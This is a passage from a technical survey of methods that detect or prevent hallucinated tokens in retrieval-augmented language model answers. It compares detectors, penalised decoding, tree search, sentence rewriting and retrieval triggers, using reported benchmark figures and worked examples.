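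Losing the later text seems to matter more than the choice of design. The base version of LettuceDetect had a span F1 of 0.55 on finished RAGTruth answers, compared with 0.36 without the later text. The first score counts characters and the second counts tokens, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The left-to-right detector scored only slightly higher, at 0.39. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the annotators who made the labels had read the whole answer.

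An F1 of 0.389 is low in absolute terms. Beccard reports a recall of 0.44, which implies a precision of about 0.35. The detector misses more than half of the hallucinated tokens, and nearly two thirds of the tokens it flags are not hallucinated.

### Penalising tokens before the model picks one

Beccard used the detector to prevent hallucinations as well as find them. At each step, the system takes the generator's most probable candidates for the next token. The detector scores each candidate as if it were already part of the answer, and the system lowers the logits of those it flags:

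new logit of w = u_w − c if the detector flags w, and u_w otherwise

The decoding rule then picks a token from the adjusted distribution. The detector has already checked this token before it enters the answer, so it doesn't have to be removed later.

In the earlier table of uncertain continuations of "opened in 19", the probabilities were 0.45 for "34", 0.40 for "32", 0.10 for "33" and 0.05 for "30". If the detector flags the three wrong years and the penalty c is 5, the probability of the correct year, "32", rises to 0.99. But if it wrongly flags only "32", the probability of "34" rises to 0.75. A false alarm can therefore make the model give a wrong answer, whereas in an ordinary detector it only causes an unnecessary warning.

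Scoring several candidates at every step is slow, so the system has a skip threshold. If the top candidate's probability is above the threshold, say 0.9, the system skips the detector. This saves time on obvious words, such as "years" in "six years", but it also lets confident errors through, such as an outdated tax rate that the generator gives a probability of 0.96.

### A simple rule for numbers

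The system can replace the trained detector with a rule that rejects any number written in digits if the source does not contain it. The rule would block "1934" in the bridge answer and allow "1932". Beccard tested it on 942 summarisation prompts from RAGTruth, so none of the following results come from question answering.

| Generator | Unsupported digit numbers before | After | Reduction | Extra runtime |
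|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 | 23 | 66% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 157 | 22 | 86% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 71 | 25 | 65% | 6% |

The rule should have removed all of these numbers. Beccard suspects that beam search let some penalised numbers back in through other partial answers. The models also sometimes wrote numbers as words, which the rule cannot check. Counting those, Beccard reports reductions of 52 to 65%.

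These figures are weak evidence that the new numbers are right. The rule checks only that a number occurs somewhere in the source, so it would miss an error like the one in the ultrasound answer. A model can also replace an invented number with the wrong one from the passage and still pass.

The rule also blocks correct arithmetic. An example passage in the *LettucePrevent* article gives a company's revenue as 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022. If a user asked how much revenue had grown, the rule would reject the right answer, 700 million, because "700" is not in the passage. The rule is therefore better suited to questions that ask for a figure stated in the passage.

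### The trained detector helps one model out of three

For other kinds of error, Beccard used the 68-million-parameter detector on 450 prompts from RAGTruth's test set. The full test set has 450 prompts, so the results probably mix questions, summaries and business descriptions. Beccard gives no separate figures for questions.

| Generator | Skip threshold | Hallucinated spans before | After | Change | Extra runtime |
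|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.99 | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |

Only the change for Llama-2-7B was statistically significant, but generation became prohibitively slow. The average time per text rose from about 10 seconds to 82, and the slowest text took about four minutes longer. With a skip threshold of 1.00, the system ran the detector at every step.

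The base version of LettuceDetect counted the hallucinated spans, and no person checked them. Both it and the detector under test were trained on RAGTruth's annotations, so they may miss the same errors. Penalizing a generator for text that one detector flags could therefore lower the other's count by more than it reduces actual hallucinations. Beccard also notes that LettuceDetect rated Llama-2-7B worse than Mistral-7B, the reverse of what Beccard expected from RAGTruth. In RAGTruth's question-answering section, though, human annotators did find more faulty answers from Llama-2-7B.

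### When the tokenizers differ

Beccard attributes the uneven results mainly to tokenizers. For example, the generator may split "1934" into "19" and "34", while the detector's tokenizer splits it into "193" and "4". When the generator has written "opened in 19", the detector receives the token "19", which never appeared at the start of a year in its training data. When "34" arrives, the detector's tokenizer has to split the text again, which removes the token "19" from the detector's input, along with any result stored for it. The detector therefore has to classify pieces of words and numbers that were rare in its training data.

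The detector was trained on Llama-3.1's token boundaries, and Beccard describes Llama-2-7B as the only generator whose boundaries match. This explanation is doubtful because Llama-2's tokenizer has 32,000 entries and splits numbers into single digits, while Llama-3.1's has about 128,000 and groups up to three digits. Mistral-7B's tokenizer resembles Llama-2's in both respects, yet the detector did not help Mistral.

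Two other differences could explain the result equally well. Llama-2-7B had the most errors to remove, and it was the only generator for which the detector examined every token. Running all three generators with the same skip threshold would be a useful first test.

Harary and colleagues got more encouraging results with a similar method. Their penalty grows as the detector's estimate of support falls, and they tested it on news summaries, with other language models as judges. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator, the share of supported sentences rose from 81.5 to 87.0% on one dataset and from 87.9 to 90.8% on another. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo generator, which uses a different tokenizer from the detector, gained less, at 2.3 and 2.4 percentage points. But a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model gained 7.8 and 6.5 points, about as much as a Llama model of the same size, so a tokenizer mismatch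 may reduce the benefit but doesn't have to eliminate it.

Their method also slowed generation far less than Beccard's. Generation with the 8-billion-parameter Llama took about 1.4 times as long as usual, even though their detector has around 15 times as many parameters as Beccard's. One likely reason is that it stores its results for the source and the prefix, so it processes only the new candidates at each step.

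### What deployed checks do

Companies already offer grounding checks for live services. None of those below is documented as scoring each token before the generator writes the next.

HaluGate is part of a request router for vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Its detector reads finished answers, although the full title of vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes the detection as "real-time". A classifier first decides whether the user's request needs factual checking. If it does, and a tool or search step has supplied source text, a ModernBERT detector modelled on LettuceDetect labels every token of the answer. The delay is typically 76 milliseconds, and under 162 in 99% of cases, whereas the model takes seconds to write the answer.

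On its own, the token detector has an F1 of 0.59. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. A language-inference model therefore compares each flagged span with the source. It removes the flag if the source supports the span, and otherwise marks the span as a contradiction or as unverifiable. In the bridge answer, it should mark "1934" as a contradiction and "after six years of work" as unverifiable. This check can remove false alarms but cannot find errors that the detector missed. Depending on the settings, the router then logs the result, attaches a warning or blocks the answer.

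Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a grounding check in its Bedrock service. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores per response, one for grounding in the source and one for relevance to the question. The service blocks a response if either score is below a threshold the customer sets, but it does not mark which words are unsupported. In the default version, called Classic, even a reasonable inference lowers the grounding score. This is stricter than Maynez and colleagues' definition, which accepts such inferences.

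AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for checking streamed answers. By default, the service holds back one or more chunks of text and checks them before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately, checks it in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem, so a user could read "opened in 1934" before the check catches it. Even in the default mode, the service may recognise an irrelevant answer only after streaming all of it, because one relevant chunk is enough for the whole response to pass.

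Microsoft's Azure has both kinds of check. As of 2025, Microsoft listed a groundedness filter that worked only on streamed answers from its hosted OpenAI models. Azure buffers streamed text by default while its filters run, so this filter probably checks chunks, as AWS's does. A separate service, introduced in Microsoft's *Quickstart*, checks text from the customer against source documents and can correct the ungrounded parts. In 2024, Microsoft described the model behind its groundedness detection as a language-inference model that judges whether the source supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The model therefore judges whole claims, which usually take several tokens to complete.

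Software between a customer and a cloud provider can also change when an answer is checked. Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests to model providers, can apply AWS's grounding check to streamed answers, but only after it has collected the complete answer.

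## What a system can do when a token is flagged

Most deployed checks run after a chunk or a whole answer is complete, then log a problem, attach a warning or block the text. A score for each token lets a system respond sooner and change less of the answer.

### Five possible responses

Suppose a detector flags "1934" as the model writes the bridge answer. The system has five main options:

| Response | When it acts | Result for the bridge answer | Cost of a false alarm |
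|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the token | As the token appears, or later | The reader sees that "1934" is doubtful | The reader checks a correct word |
| Stop and abstain | At the alarm | The answer ends, or "I don't know" replaces it | The reader loses a correct answer |
| Go back and rewrite | At the alarm, or at the end of the sentence | The system deletes the year or the sentence, and the model tries again | Extra time, and perhaps a worse sentence |
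| Choose another continuation | Before the token enters the answer | The model writes "1932" instead | The model may replace a right word with a wrong one |
| Search for more text | At the alarm | The model continues with new passages about the bridge | Extra time, and perhaps irrelevant text |

Stopping, rewriting and searching protect the reader only if the system delays showing the most recent text, because it cannot take back a word the reader has already seen.

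Searching makes sense when the passages lack the answer, although a sufficiency check before the model started answering could often have caught that. A search helps little when the passage already contains the answer. The model had "opened in 1932" in its prompt when it wrote "1934", and a new search for the opening date would probably return the same passage. A search might find a source for the six years of work, but the user did not ask about them, so deleting the phrase is simpler.

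Rewriting and choosing another continuation suit answerable questions better, because the model can often produce the right token. In the earlier example of an uncertain model, "32" had a probability of 0.40 after "opened in 19". If the system goes back to that point and samples three continuations, the chance that at least one has the right year is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. The detector must then identify the correct one. If the model is confidently wrong and gives "32" a probability of only 0.02, ten samples include the right year 18% of the time, so highlighting or stopping is safer.

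Abstaining is most wasteful when a question is answerable, because the reader could have had a correct answer. Obeso and colleagues found that, even on questions without a passage, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### How false alarms add up

A detector makes a decision at every token, so a small error rate per token becomes a large one per answer. If it wrongly flags each supported token with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a fully supported answer of n tokens is

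1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.01 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87. The last column below assumes 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, 950 of them without hallucinations, which is roughly the share for the better models on RAGTruth's questions.

| Supported tokens wrongly flagged | Chance of a false alarm in a 200-token answer | Correct answers interrupted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 823 |
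| 0.1% | 18% | 172 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 19 |

At the 1% rate, a system that stopped at the first alarm would be useless because it would interrupt 823 correct answers to catch at most 50 bad ones. A system that highlighted flagged words instead would mark two in a typical correct answer, which readers might tolerate.

In practice, false flags probably cluster, because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts. If they always came in runs of five, a 200-token answer would contain 0.4 runs on average, and the chance of at least one false flag in the answer would fall from 87% to about 33%. Measuring the rate per answer is therefore better than calculating it from the rate per token.

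In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) take responses without a failure and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a fixed share of them, such as 5%, trigger any alarm. They then measure when the first alarm comes relative to the start of each failure. They studied models that get stuck in repetition loops, so the numbers do not carry over to hallucination, but their results show that a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise its alarm too late. Probes at every layer of one model had an AUROC above 0.96 for whole responses, yet the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst.

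Itkin measured how many tokens detectors took to flag hallucinations on all three tasks in the RAGTruth test set. The detectors used text statistics, entailment scores and token probabilities, without seeing later text. When allowed one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, every detector caught fewer than a third of first hallucinations. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the ones they caught. Most hallucinated spans are shorter than that, so a typical alarm would come after the span had ended. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a rate of about 0.01% per token, which is a hundred times stricter, and the detectors would catch even fewer hallucinations.

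In theory, detection could be much faster. A classical bound says that the average delay is at least about

ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of supported tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token adds. With γ = 100 and an estimated D of 3.5, the bound is 1.3 tokens. However, the estimate of D treats the detector's inputs as independent bell curves, and Itkin blames the same simplification for the poor results of one of the tested detectors. The true limit could be quite different.

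### Waiting for more evidence

A system can reduce false alarms by acting only after two flagged tokens in a row. If false flags are independent and occur on 1% of supported tokens, this rule lowers the chance of a false alarm in a 200-token answer from 87% to 2%. The reduction is smaller if false flags cluster.

Requiring two flags in a row also misses more errors. Suppose the detector flags each hallucinated token half the time, independently of the others. In a five-token span, the chance of at least one flag is 97%, but the chance of two in a row is 59%. If the tokenizer keeps "1934" as one token, the rule catches a wrong year only if the detector also flags a neighbouring token. De Negri and colleagues tried requiring several consecutive flags for repetition loops, and this did not make the first alarm earlier.

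Another option is to wait for the end of the sentence. By then, the detector can use the words that follow "after", whether they are "six years of work" or something the passage supports. Checking once per sentence also requires fewer decisions than checking every token. If each sentence has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-sentence answer has about a 10% chance of at least one. However, the reader must either wait for each sentence or may read an error before it is checked. The bridge answer is a single sentence, so this check would come no earlier than a check of the finished answer.

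### Searching over possible continuations

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that uses a token-level detector to choose what a model writes next. Training such a detector requires labels for unfinished text. One earlier method cut answers off at random points and gave each fragment the label of the whole answer, so a fragment that ended before an error was still labeled as bad. Another gave every token the label of the whole answer.

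Their alternative, called RIPA, labels tokens as grounded up to the first hallucination and as hallucinated from there to the end. In the bridge answer, the hallucinated label starts at "1934". If the model then added the correct sentence "Holt designed it", those words would also be labeled hallucinated. RIPA labels therefore show whether the answer so far contains a hallucination, and a search needs this information to compare unfinished answers. They are unsuitable for highlighting because they would mark everything after the first error.

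Choi and colleagues generated the training data automatically. They cut a reference text at a random point, had a language model finish it at a high temperature, and labelled the new part as hallucinated. For dialogue, they also paired replies with unrelated source texts. Some of the new words were surely not hallucinated, so the labels contain errors.

To write each token, KCTS runs a tree search with four steps:

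1. Starting from the current prefix, it follows the most promising branch of possible next tokens to its end.
2. It extends that branch with the model's most probable next tokens.
3. The detector scores the new prefix for groundedness.
4. The system averages this score into every token along the branch.

After a fixed number of rounds, it writes the next token that the search visited most often. The most promising token at each point is the one with the highest value of

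V + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

V is the token's average groundedness score so far, p is its probability under the language model, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to the token before it. The constant c determines how much the search favours probable tokens it has rarely visited. Suppose "34" has a probability of 0.45 and a groundedness score of 0.2, while "32" has a probability of 0.40 and a groundedness score of 0.9. If c = 1 and the search has visited each once, the total is 0.2 + 0.45 × √2/2 = 0.52 for "34" and 1.18 for "32", so the search continues along "1932".

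Choi and colleagues tested KCTS on dialogue and news summaries, not question answering. Three people rated 100 dialogue replies and 50 summaries on a three-point scale:

| System | Dialogue, groundedness | Summaries, groundedness | Summaries, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 1.95 | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| Flan-T5-XL with FUDGE, an earlier method | 2.19 | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| Flan-T5-XL with KCTS | 2.37 | 2.97 | 2.40 |
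| ChatGPT (2023) | 2.62 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

This is direct evidence that the text was better supported, and there was no sign that summaries became less complete. The evidence is limited because two of the three raters co-wrote the study and agreement on completeness was low. In dialogue, KCTS also copied slightly more from the source, but its replies were better grounded even when the raters excluded copied replies.

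The RIPA labels account for part of the gain. On an automatic measure of groundedness in dialogue, replacing the older labels with RIPA raised FUDGE's score from 83.5 to 87.9 out of 100 and tree search's from 83.9 to 91.8. Early guidance also had a lasting effect. When KCTS chose only the first five tokens and the model wrote the rest unaided, the score was 85.9, compared with 75.7 for the model alone.

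The search takes a lot of compute because the language model and the detector each run once per round for every token written. Beccard's later system, LettucePrevent, penalises flagged candidates directly instead of searching a tree, but it significantly reduced hallucinations for only one of three models.

### Going back to the last good sentence

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wait for the end of each sentence before they act. Their detector, SynCheck, combines several kinds of signal covered in earlier sections:

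- the lowest and the average token probability
- the average and the highest entropy, and for some tasks a measure computed from hidden states
- how much the next-token probabilities change when the passage is removed
- the score of a small model that judges whether the passage supports the sentence.

A small neural network turns these signals into one score per sentence. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on RAGTruth answers and on three sets of biographies. They report an AUROC above 0.85 across six tasks, but this is an average over tasks and models. The average was 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.87 for Mistral-7B, and the AUROC was as low as 0.76 on one set of biographies. On RAGTruth's questions, SynCheck scored 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The support-judging model alone scored 0.77 and 0.88, so the other signals added very little for Mistral.

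The decoding method FOD uses each sentence's score to rewrite answers. The model writes normally until a sentence scores below 0.7. FOD deletes that sentence and keeps everything before it. It then samples six possible next sentences and discards any that score below 0.85. From the rest, it keeps the two partial answers with the highest average scores. It extends both in the same way, with three samples each, until one is finished. If no sample passes, the answer ends there.

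Wu and colleagues compared FOD with other ways of responding to a flagged token, using RAGTruth's questions. A language model split each answer into short statements, and an automatic checker judged whether the passages supported them.

| Response | Llama-2-7B, supported | Llama-2-7B, statements per answer | Mistral-7B, supported | Mistral-7B, statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 10.9 | 72.5% | 7.4 |
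| Abstain if any sentence scores below 0.7 | 63.9% | 3.5 | 70.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop before the first such sentence | 73.7% | 4.0 | 78.1% | 1.3 |
| Write six answers and keep the best | 74.5% | 9.3 | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Context-aware decoding | 71.0% | 10.4 | 75.9% | 7.1 |
| FOD | 76.8% | 4.3 | 84.6% | 4.0 |

Context-aware decoding raises the probability of tokens that the passage makes more likely, without using a detector. The share of supported statements excludes abstentions, which count as zero statements.

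FOD clearly reduced the share of unsupported statements, but it also removed 61% of all statements for Llama and 46% for Mistral. Multiplying the two columns gives rough counts per answer. For Llama, FOD cut unsupported statements from about 4.1 to 1.0 and supported ones from 6.8 to 3.3. Keeping the best of six answers cut unsupported statements to about 2.4 and lost no supported ones. This may be better for a reader who wants a full answer, although the system cannot show any text until it has written all six.

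Shorter answers do not explain the whole gain. When Wu and colleagues compared only the first few sentences of each answer, FOD's were still better supported than those from ordinary or context-aware decoding. But counting statements does not show how many of the lost ones were padding and how many were needed to answer the question.

Abstention withheld most of the content here and left the remaining answers about as unreliable as before. We would expect this when one low-scoring sentence among many is enough to discard an answer.

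SynCheck needs a second run of the model without the passage, and FOD writes and checks six sentences at each step. With 7-billion-parameter models on two graphics processors, an answer took about 30 seconds. But the detector does not need access to the model that writes the answer. Using signals from Llama-2-7B, it reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87 on three other models' answers to questions.

### Rewriting fragments by self-checking

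Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, check both tokens and longer fragments, without a trained detector. Each candidate token gets the score

0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

Token-Guard computes the cosine similarity between each candidate token's hidden state and the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. For the first token, the average comes from the prompt. Token-Guard rejects candidates that score below 0.4 and joins accepted tokens into fragments.

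Token-Guard scores each fragment by combining its token scores, the smoothness of its hidden states and its similarity to the prompt. It accepts fragments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For those in between, the model rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. Token-Guard then assembles the fragments into complete lines of reasoning and scores each for consistency. If the score is too low, it generates new ones, and after two failed rounds it replies "cannot answer".

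The token score doesn't directly compare a claim with the passage. In the uncertain bridge example, the probability term is 0.18 for "34" and 0.16 for "32", and the hidden states for two such similar years may well be about equally close to the average. The wrong year could easily get the better score, and an error the model made confidently would score even better.

Token-Guard nevertheless did well on question-answering data. The table gives F1 for word overlap with a reference answer, out of 100:

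| Model and method | RAGTruth | DROP, history questions | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7 | 44.2 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 20.5 | 49.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Token-Guard | 43.9 | 68.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.1 | 65.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 69.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Token-Guard | 45.9 | 71.8 | 54.0 |

In one example, the passage says that the American football player Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. The question, which can be answered from the passage, was how many yards Gore scored in the first half. Token-Guard gave the expected answer, 61. Two other methods gave 148, and three gave the response that the answer was not in the passage.

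The answers in these results are closer to the references. This is good evidence that they are better, but only indirect evidence that they contain fewer hallucinations, because a high-scoring answer can still include invented detail. Part of the gain comes from the prompt, which tells the model to rely on the supplied text and use a standard answer format. Token-Guard's average F1 on RAGTruth and the DROP history questions fell from 56.2 to 43.9 without this prompt, and from 56.2 to 37.3 without the token scores.

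Token-Guard scored slightly lower on conciseness because its explanations were more detailed, so its answers do not seem to have become shorter. It also did not help every model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its F1 on RAGTruth was 15.7, compared with 32.7 for step-by-step reasoning.

Token-Guard is too slow for most live use. Across four test sets, it took 113 seconds and generated about 12,100 tokens per question, compared with 10 seconds and 780 tokens for step-by-step reasoning.

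### Searching when the detector raises an alarm

Other systems use a live detector to decide when to search. In the two below, the model starts without a passage, so the detector checks for gaps in the model's memory rather than departures from a supplied text.

In *RaDIO*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues trained a small neural network on a model's last-layer hidden states. To make the training data, they cut Wikipedia articles just before a name, date or other entity and had Llama-2-7B continue. They labelled the text as hallucinated if the model's first entity did not match the original. This would mislabel a true continuation that mentioned a different fact.

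When the detector flags a token, RaDIO cuts the answer there and builds a search query from the most important words so far. It then adds the retrieved documents to the prompt, and the model continues from the cut.

*DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second detector that runs before the answer begins. It predicts whether the model can answer from memory, based on how the model's reliance is spread over the words of the question. If it predicts that the model can't, DioR searches before answering. The live detector then checks for errors that the early one did not predict.

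Both systems used Llama-2-7B on questions that often require several facts. The table shows F1 scores, which measure overlap with the reference answer. DRAGIN is an earlier system that triggers a search based on the model's uncertainty and attention.

| System | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.223 | 0.275 | 0.173 |
| One search before answering | 0.255 | 0.150 | 0.226 |
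| DRAGIN | 0.294 | 0.314 | 0.188 |
| RaDIO | 0.317 | 0.351 | 0.239 |
| DioR | 0.335 | 0.379 | 0.245 |
| DioR without the early detector | 0.327 | 0.363 | 0.233 |
| DioR with a token-probability rule as its live detector | 0.301 | 0.319 | 0.197 |

The live detector contributes more than the early one. Replacing it with a rule that searches whenever a token's probability falls below 0.5 lowers F1 by 0.03 to 0.06, while removing the early detector lowers it by 0.01 to 0.02.

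The benefit over a single search is less certain. On IIRC, searching once before answering comes within 0.02 of DioR's score. On HotpotQA, the F1 reported for one search must be wrong, because it is below the exact-match score of 0.164, and F1 can never be lower than exact match.

These gains are in answer quality. Neither system's results show fewer unsupported statements. RaDIO's results include a "hallucinated count" that is usually lower than DRAGIN's, but it equals the number of searches in every row, so it appears to be a count of alarms rather than errors.

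It is also unclear whether the answers became less complete. On HotpotQA, RaDIO's token count was 269 per question and DRAGIN's was 695. Each generation was limited to 256 tokens, so both counts probably include discarded drafts and do not give the length of the final answer.
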